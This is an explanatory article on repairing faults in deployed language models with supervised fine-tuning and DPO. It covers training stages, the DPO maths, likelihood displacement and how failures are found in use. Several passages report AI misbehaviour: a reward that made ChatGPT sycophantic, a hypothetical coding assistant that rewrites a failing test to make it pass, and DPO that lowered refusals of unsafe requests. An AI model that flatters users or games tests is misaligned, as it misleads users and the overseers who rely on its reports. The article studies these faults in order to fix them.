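# Fixing flaws in a deployed language model with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

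## How a language model becomes a product, and what can be wrong with it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. After release, users run into faults that no test caught, such as flattery, invented facts, odd verbal habits and bad advice to people in distress. Developers then collect examples of the fault, write or select better answers, and train the model again. Much of this retraining uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked better and one worse. How well the retraining works depends on what caused the fault, and finding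 the cause takes some knowledge of how companies build these models.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming because all of them improve its predictions. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

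The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. It continues the text it is given, which may not produce an answer. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), gives the usual example: a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, includes real examples from the base model GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in some code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behaviour, and they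 add that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, which suggests that it often had the knowledge but did not reliably answer.

Post-training is all the training after this stage that shapes how the model behaves. It usually starts with SFT, in which people or existing models write answers to a wide range of prompts and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it did earlier with web pages. Next is preference training, in which raters or another model compare answers to the same prompt and training favours the better one. DPO trains the model directly on these pairs with a classification-style loss, while an older method first trains a separate "reward model" to predict the raters' choices. The last step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring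 ones more likely.

One practical reason for putting imitation first is that RL can only favour some attempts over others if their scores differ. Verma trained a model to use a search engine and found that, before any SFT, its queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the same format check. The attempts all received the same score, so RL had no differences to learn from. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, RL began to make progress with the same scoring.

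The sequence varies by developer. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and RL as the typical components. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, drops DPO and runs RL against a reward model, so the model trains on its own answers instead of a fixed set of preference pairs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT updates that also go straight from SFT to RL, with scores from many sources at once.

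*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the best public record of the relative size of the training stages, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. Its reasoning model with 32 billion weights was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Post-training then used about 2.25 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 RL prompts. Training took some 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, about 47 of them for the base model and 9 for post-training, and cost around $2.75 million. In the smaller, 7-billion-weight version, the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 77.9 after SFT to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 88.2 after RL, while the score on competition mathematics problems rose at each stage.

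Strictly, a "base model" is one that has had only base training, but practitioners also use the term for whatever model they start from. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers, applies it to GPT-4.1 mini, a finished assistant. Even a base model in the strict sense may have been trained on some examples of an assistant's work. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base training. A fault reported as "already in the base model" therefore came from the base-training text if the term is used strictly, but may have come from somebody's earlier post-training if it is used loosely.

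### Why comparatively few examples are enough

Two hundred thousand preference pairs are very little data compared with trillions of tokens, but they are enough because of transfer learning. Once a model has learned language and facts from a large amount of text, it takes comparatively few examples to redirect it, since they only have to show what to do with existing knowledge. Transfer in general means any effect of training in one setting on behaviour in another, and it can be unwelcome as well as useful.

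Fine-tuning a pretrained model came to language processing from computer vision, where engineers had long started from networks already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. A 2015 attempt to do the same with language models needed millions of documents from the target field. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, reduced that number with a method called ULMFiT. They trained a model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, continued on text from the task, and finally trained it to sort that text into categories. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many. *Low-Shot Classification* (2019) called it one of the first popular uses of fine-tuning in the field. Howard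 and Ruder also warned that fine-tuning too aggressively makes a model lose what it learned in pretraining. This failure, known as catastrophic forgetting, is also a risk in every later repair.

Four years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the principle to following instructions of any kind. Forty contractors supplied the human judgements, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for comparisons. Labellers then preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest model, SFT and RL together took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. The tuned models also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although these made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. This is encouraging for repairs, because a behaviour taught on some kinds of request may carry over to others. Post-training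 has since become somewhat more demanding. It took about a sixth of the calendar time for Olmo 3, and the team then ran RL for another 21 days to produce an improved version.

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight or only a small added set. Adjusting every weight produces a second full copy of the model, which takes up 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained a correction to them. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix *W*, a grid of *d* by *k* numbers, with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and *r* is very small. For the largest matrices they dealt with, 12,288 by 12,288, setting *r* = 4 reduces the numbers to train from 151 million to about 98,000. Since they corrected only some of GPT-3's matrices, the stored result shrank ten-thousandfold, to 35 megabytes. An operator can keep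 one copy of the model, swap corrections in and out, and undo a repair by subtracting *BA*.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines on the Llama and Qwen families of models, compared LoRA's small correction with full fine-tuning over a wide range of sizes and training speeds. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size usual in post-training, provided it was applied to all the layers of the network, but fell behind when the data exceeded the correction's capacity. Corrective datasets tend to be small, so this result favours using LoRA for repairs. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure even when they score equally.

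### Four ways to change a model in use

Retraining is the slowest remedy, and often a company reaches for something else first.

A company can roll back a faulty update, which means putting an older version of the model back into service. When an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o flatter its users, the full rollback took OpenAI around 24 hours. A rollback needs no new training or diagnosis, but it does need an older version without the fault, and it loses the update's other improvements. Business customers who build on a company's models have less control, since the company decides how long old versions stay available. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, and gives October 23, 2026 as the end date for the first GPT-4o release.

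An even faster fix is to edit the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI changed its prompt on the Sunday night before the rollback began and credits the change with quickly reducing much of the harm. Such an edit takes almost no work, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and the model may follow the instruction imperfectly. The best-known example concerns the habit OpenAI's models had developed of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 was already in training before the company found the cause. The prompt for its coding tool, Codex, therefore told the model to leave out such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared in the prompt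 twice.

A filter is a separate check on what goes into the model or comes out of it. The crudest kind blocks particular words, and Ouyang and colleagues list it among several older remedies. A word list takes minutes to write and works at once, but it blocks a word even where it is appropriate. OpenAI found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were tics of the same kind as "goblin", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a ban on all the creatures would have spoiled many good answers. A more discerning filter is itself a model, which somebody has to train and then run on every message.

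Retraining changes the weights, so it may remove the fault wherever it occurs. The computing is affordable for a company of any size. In the Olmo 3 project, the SFT stage took about two days, including evaluation. The training runs used over two million examples and cost roughly $74,000 at the team's own price of $2 per processor-hour. OpenAI suggests far fewer examples for a DPO job, thousands to tens of thousands of preference pairs. Most of the delay comes from finding the cause, building the examples and checking that nothing else broke. Access is also a limit, because OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Its customers will have to rely on prompts and filters, or retrain a model whose weights are public.

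### Sorting faults by cause

Two faults can look alike to a user and need quite different treatment, so it helps to sort them by what probably produced them.

The mildest flaw is a wrong style or habit. For example, a shop's assistant might respond to a question about a late parcel by curtly demanding the order number, when the shop wants a warmer reply. The model can write warmly but does not by default. OpenAI recommends SFT and DPO for such problems.

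Missing knowledge is a different kind of flaw. An assistant may quote last year's returns policy because it has never seen the new one, and training it on examples of confident answers will not supply every fact it lacks. For entirely new knowledge, OpenAI advises against SFT and suggests retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model.

A model may have all the facts a task requires and still lack the ability to do it. InstructGPT, for example, often struggled with requests that had several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Practice can help if the model sometimes succeeds. In its guide, OpenAI warns against using DPO for completely new tasks and against using RL where the model has no initial skill, which is consistent with what happened to Verma's search agent. The guide is a vendor's advice and reports no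 experiments to support these distinctions, but they are a sensible starting point.

A model can learn a fault from a bad incentive in earlier training. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores used in RL. People sometimes click approval for agreement, and the company thinks this probably made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Such faults easily pass for matters of style. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their instruction to labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. OpenAI similarly traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality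 accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also grew in training samples without it. If developers correct the answers but leave such a reward in place, the next round of training can bring the fault back.

The hardest flaw to find is a disposition that appears only in unusual situations. A coding assistant might work honestly for months, then rewrite a test to make it pass when the test keeps failing and a deadline is close. Ordinary checks would never show this disposition. Ouyang and colleagues measured a milder case. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. A developer who tested only with the respectful instruction would have recorded an improvement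 and missed the other two results.

Two terms describe how a repair can fall short. A narrow fix removes a fault in the situations trained on but leaves it in others. If OpenAI had trained its models only against the word "goblin", they might well have kept mentioning trolls and pigeons. A deeper defect is a fault whose cause remains after the repair, so it can return when conditions change. The Codex instruction, for example, suppressed mentions of the creatures without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants them back. Retraining can also leave a cause in place, which is harder to notice because no separate instruction can be removed to reveal the fault.

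Several kinds of evidence can help show which faults retraining removes. Theory can establish what a training objective rewards, and so what it could achieve with ideal data, which real data never are. Observation of live use shows how often a fault occurs among actual users, provided somebody knows to look for it. Company case reports cover repairs to the largest models, but the company chooses what to publish and has usually changed several things at once, so the cause of an improvement is uncertain. Controlled experiments can identify the cause by comparing a repaired copy of a model with an untreated one, but they often use smaller models and simpler faults. Studies of a model's weights and the activity they produce can sometimes distinguish a fault that has gone from one that is only suppressed.

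## What the two training objectives reward

A training objective is a loss, a formula that turns the model's behaviour on the training examples into a single number. Training changes the weights to lower that number. Behaviour that the formula leaves out changes only as a side effect, so the formulas for SFT and DPO are a good guide to which flaws each method can fix and which unintended changes to expect.

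### Supervised fine-tuning

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of about 13.5%, the whole answer has a probability of about four in a billion billion. Researchers therefore use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. This answer has a log-probability of −40, and a change of 1 multiplies or divides its probability by *e*, about 2.7.

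The SFT loss for a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is the negative of this sum:

SFT loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here p is the probability under the model being trained. The loss is zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to each token in turn, so training raises the probability of the answer shown. The bad answer the developer wants to remove is not in the formula. Since all probabilities add up to 1, raising the good answer's probability must lower the probability of some other answer, but it need not be the bad one.

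Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether this indirect effect is substantial. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers from preference pairs and measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other. Ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They did not find this surprising, because training on only the preferred answers does not teach the model how the two answers compare.

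SFT also weights every token alike. If a corrected answer of 200 tokens differs from the faulty one only in a date, the date contributes just one or two terms to the sum. The model learns just as much from the answer's length, its tone and any mistakes the writer left in. This matters for writing and coding assistants whose users correct their drafts, which Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. SFT on a corrected draft treats it as ideal, although the user may have improved it only partly. Preference training on the same records needs only the weaker assumption that the correction is better than the draft. The researchers proved error bounds for both approaches and found that the better choice depends on the user, the data and the model.

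### Deriving DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model.

The derivation begins with an assumption about raters known as the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer y has a hidden score, or reward, r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

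P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess.

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one draws answers from the new model and averages log [p(y) / p₀(y)], where p₀ is the probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. RLHF maximises

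average r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

where the number β (beta) sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, the model could collapse into giving a single high-scoring answer, or drift towards text so unusual that the reward model's scores no longer mean much.

This problem has an exact solution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each scaled up or down according to the reward. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). Only the KL term depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p*, so p* maximises the objective.

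The solution is hard to use directly, because Z covers every answer that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log [p*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so subtracting one reward from another cancels the β log Z term. This leaves a formula for raters' preferences that contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models. DPO puts the model in training in the place of p* and adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

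DPO loss = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)])

The expression inside σ is the margin. Computing it requires only the probabilities of two existing texts under two models, with no reward model and no sampling during training.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as RLHF or better. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, it chose DPO's about 61% of the time. The figure was 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RL algorithm for this work.

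### The gradient, beta and the reference model

Each DPO training step raises log p(y⁺) and lowers log p(y⁻), with a strength proportional to β × σ(−margin). The model starts identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and σ(−margin) is 0.5. As a pair's margin grows, its weight shrinks, and pairs where the model has made less progress have relatively more influence on the updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

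Beta (β) determines how far a given preference should move the model. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer one answer to another, which is odds of 3 to 1. With β = 1, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds between the two answers by 3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide allows values from 0 to 2 and recommends starting around 1, although its example uses 0.1.

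DPO measures change relative to the reference model, so it rewards a tenfold increase in an answer's probability equally whether the answer was probable or improbable to begin with. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the pairs as the reference. If it is not available, they first run SFT on the chosen answers so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data. OpenAI also recommends SFT before DPO, but because the model will then already prefer correct responses. Chen and colleagues' results give little support to OpenAI's reason, since SFT on preferred answers barely improved the ranking.

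### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. The rejected answer is about 148 times more likely than the chosen one, as one might expect when a model has a flaw that needs fixing. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen to −39 and the rejected answer's has fallen to −38. The changes are +1 and −3, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

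Suppose that training had led to −42 and −45 instead. The changes are −2 and −10, the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371, which is much better by DPO's measure. The chosen answer is now 20 times likelier than the rejected one, but about 7.4 times less likely than it was before training. Both answers have lost probability, which must have gone to answers outside the pair.

### Rankings that stay wrong

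The state at −39 and −38 can be the optimum of the objective, even though training may look unfinished there. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the ideal model that perfect optimisation of either DPO or RLHF would produce, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by (a / (1 − a))^(1/β), where a is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. In the example, the ideal model ranks the chosen answer higher only if more than 62% of raters prefer it. If 60% do, the ideal odds are almost the same as at −39 and −38, with the rejected answer still ahead.

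Tulu 2 7B, an open model trained with DPO, ranked 53% of pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset correctly after an adjustment for length, while perfect optimisation would have achieved 97% at a middling value of β. Two models from Google and Meta scored 54% and 53%, so the shortfall is not limited to one DPO model. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because a model may write good answers while ranking answers from other sources badly. But they found that DPO rarely corrected the reference model's wrong rankings.

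Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer so strongly that even the ideal RLHF model would favour it. This conclusion seems too strong, because the Bradley-Terry model concerns rewards, and nothing in the derivation requires the ideal model to rank the two answers correctly. In such a case, both methods have the same ideal model, which favours the rejected answer.

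Their point about training dynamics is better founded. Since a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, the training signal may fade before the chosen answer becomes as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and a starting gap of 5, as in the example, σ falls only from 0.5 to 0.38 by the time the two answers are equally likely. With a gap of 50, it would fall to 0.007. DPO may therefore stall on the faults a model is most prone to, even when the loss is very low.

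### Likelihood displacement

The outcome at −42 and −45 is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability during preference training even though its lead over the rejected answer grows. This can be harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as rewordings of the chosen one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

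Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They trained three small models with SFT and then with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also cut the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long answers or large numbers of examples, none of which can explain a result with one prompt and one-token answers.

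Razin and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and the better a token's vector matches the model's current internal state, the more probable the token is. A DPO step moves the internal state along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, subtraction removes most of what they share. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the remaining direction may have little to do with negation, and the vector for "Yes" may happen to lie along it.

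For longer answers, the similarity that matters is between hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes at each position before it predicts the next token. Razin and colleagues add up these vectors for each answer and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = (chosen sum · rejected sum) − (chosen sum · chosen sum)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score predicts more displacement. The derivation simplifies matters by treating the embeddings as freely adjustable numbers, so the researchers tested it on actual models. They sorted pairs from two standard datasets by CHES score and trained on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the further the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Counting how many edits would turn one answer into the other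 did not predict displacement. A developer who screens pairs for similar wording may therefore miss the dangerous ones.

In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused most such requests. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model, marked refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out test prompts. A team monitoring only the loss would have concluded that the training had worked. The data targeted only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

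### Remedies and variants

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. The added term rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable, whatever happens to the rejected one. In the worked example, any weight on the SFT term above about 0.05 makes −39 and −38 the better outcome.

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen answer has fallen below its reference probability. The penalty is βλ times the fall in log-probability, where the developer sets λ. With λ = 5, the outcome at −42 and −45 has a loss of 0.798, which is higher than the loss before training.

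Developers can also filter the data instead of changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Training on a more varied set of answers, written by many models and labelled by people, also avoided displacement. This evidence comes from two small models and one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that developers should examine their pairs before changing the loss.

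Other variants each drop one of DPO's assumptions. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the Bradley-Terry model. DPO in effect uses the log-odds of a preference as its reward, as *MallowsPO* (2024) points out, and log-odds have no upper limit. They are 4.6 for a 99% preference and infinite for a unanimous one. Most preference datasets record a single verdict per pair, so every preference looks unanimous and the loss always favours a wider gap. IPO uses the plain probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, is

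IPO loss = (log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, this loss is lowest when the chosen answer has gained exactly 5 on the rejected one, and any further gain increases the loss. But IPO still measures only the difference. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 3 and the rejected answer's by 8, the loss is 0, although the chosen answer has become 20 times less likely. Razin and colleagues found this displacement with IPO too.

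The table applies these formulas to the worked example. The columns give the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss, with β = 0.1 | Start: −40, −35 | −39, −38 | −42, −45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.371 |
| DPO plus SFT term (weight 0.1) | 4.693 | 4.413 | 4.571 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.798 |
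| IPO | 25 | 1 | 9 |

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers labelled good or bad, such as by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, rather than pairs of answers. *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as computing the same log-ratio as DPO for each answer and counting it as a gain or loss against a baseline, an idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people judge risky choices. *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports experiments in which it matched or beat methods that use pairs.

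Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. Its reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and the chosen answer's reward has to exceed the rejected answer's by a set amount. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this is attractive because the quantity in training now agrees with what the model is likely to write. If both answers in the worked example have 20 tokens, SimPO compares −1.95 with −1.90 in the middle state and counts the pair as still wrong. *SimPO* (2024) reports better results than existing methods across various set-ups. Dropping the reference model is a drawback for repairs, because it is the part of the DPO loss that ties the new model to the old one, and the developer wants to keep most of the old model's behaviour.

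### Limits that more data or a bigger model may not remove

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can assign any set of probabilities to its answers. Real models have a limited number of weights, which many answers share. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a small example in which this limitation makes DPO harm the model, even with unlimited, error-free preference data.

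The example has three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts by giving each the same probability. The model has a single adjustable weight. Raising it makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Raters prefer answer 1, so DPO raises the weight, which also makes answer 2, the best of the three, less likely. If the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, for instance, the probability of answer 2 falls from 33% to 19% and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. If most comparisons had been between answers 1 and 2, DPO would have lowered the weight instead. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have improved the average reward in either case, because it takes account of all three answers in proportion to how often the model gives them.

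The example shows that the mix of comparisons can matter as much as their accuracy, but a model with one weight is an extreme case, so it cannot show how often models with billions of weights have the same problem. To reduce the problem, Gopalan and colleagues developed AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to account for the part of the reward that the model cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general chat preferences and tested it on exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues were testing their own method, but DPO also gained much less than the older variants, IPO and DPO-Positive.

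DPO is also limited when raters' preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this mismatch sets a minimum error that remains however large the language model becomes. Bradley-Terry gives each answer a single score, so the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 95%, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. OpenAI's guide tells customers to keep their preferences in a consistent order, so that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. This advice is sensible but does not prevent the mismatch, since the preferences in this example already follow it.

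Preference pairs also don't show when the rejected answer would have been right. An answer with three bullet points, rejected because the user asked for two, would be fine for a user who asked for three. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, took near misses like this from a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and wrote new prompts that those answers would satisfy. They then added 282 reversed pairs, in which the rejected answer wins under its new prompt, to 1,443 ordinary pairs. On fresh examples, this raised the share of reversed pairs that the model ranked correctly from 6.8% to 62.3%, and the ranking under the original prompts held up. DPO's formula treats each prompt separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so an answer that appears only as the rejected one may become less likely under every prompt.

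### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

Standard DPO is offline, because its pairs are fixed in advance, while RLHF is on-policy, because the model trains on its own fresh answers. Much of the theory comparing the two concerns coverage, the extent to which the training answers include those that a good model would give. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods need good coverage of all possible answers to be sure of finding the best model, while on-policy RL needs it only for some. If a good answer is missing from a fixed dataset, training does not push the model towards it, whereas a model that generates new answers during training may produce it. Gopalan and colleagues add that even full coverage does not guarantee success, since training fails in their example although all three answers have ample probability at the start.

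DPO can also be run on-policy, where the developer samples pairs from the current model, labels them, trains, and repeats. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that, with large enough batches, each round produces a model whose samples cover the good answers better, which makes the next round more accurate. Any method that samples only from the starting model needs exponentially more data to reach the same precision. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which offline DPO and RLHF perform equally well and on-policy DPO beats both. Some of DPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come from the fixed dataset rather than the loss.

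Pairs sampled from the model can also cause trouble. They did in the refusal experiment, because a model that usually refuses tends to produce two refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled these pairs only once, before training, so the experiment does not test repeated sampling. But fresh samples will also be alike if the model usually answers in the same way, and a developer would still have to check that the two answers in a pair differ in the way that matters.

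On-policy RL's theoretical advantage over DPO in Gopalan and colleagues' example depends on an accurate reward model. The ChatGPT updates that produced flattery and goblins lacked one, and optimising their inaccurate rewards more efficiently would have made the results worse.

Theory is least useful for predicting how a repaired model will behave on prompts outside the training data, which is the question that matters most for repairs. Neither loss contains a term for those prompts. Rafailov and colleagues tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's. The result was encouraging, but they left the question open. When answers are long, theory also generally cannot predict which ones will gain the displaced probability. Razin and colleagues could identify the harm in their experiment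 because any answer to an unsafe request is easy to classify as refusal or compliance. A fault such as flattery is harder to classify, so a developer would have to read what the repaired model writes.

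## How failures are found in real use

Nobody can read everything a popular chatbot writes, so developers search for signs that a conversation went badly, then read those conversations or have another model read them. Most of these signs are user reactions, and each kind reveals some faults better than others.

### Ratings, complaints and edits

The most obvious signal is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, but users seldom leave one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left them when saying goodbye. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones. A lack of hearts may therefore reflect the topic or a proper refusal rather than a fault. When Han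 and colleagues trained a model to earn hearts, it received up to 28% more in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much of this training produced a model that kept adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to the end of its replies.

Users may also approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed their moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who read only conversations rated thumbs-down would miss many of them.

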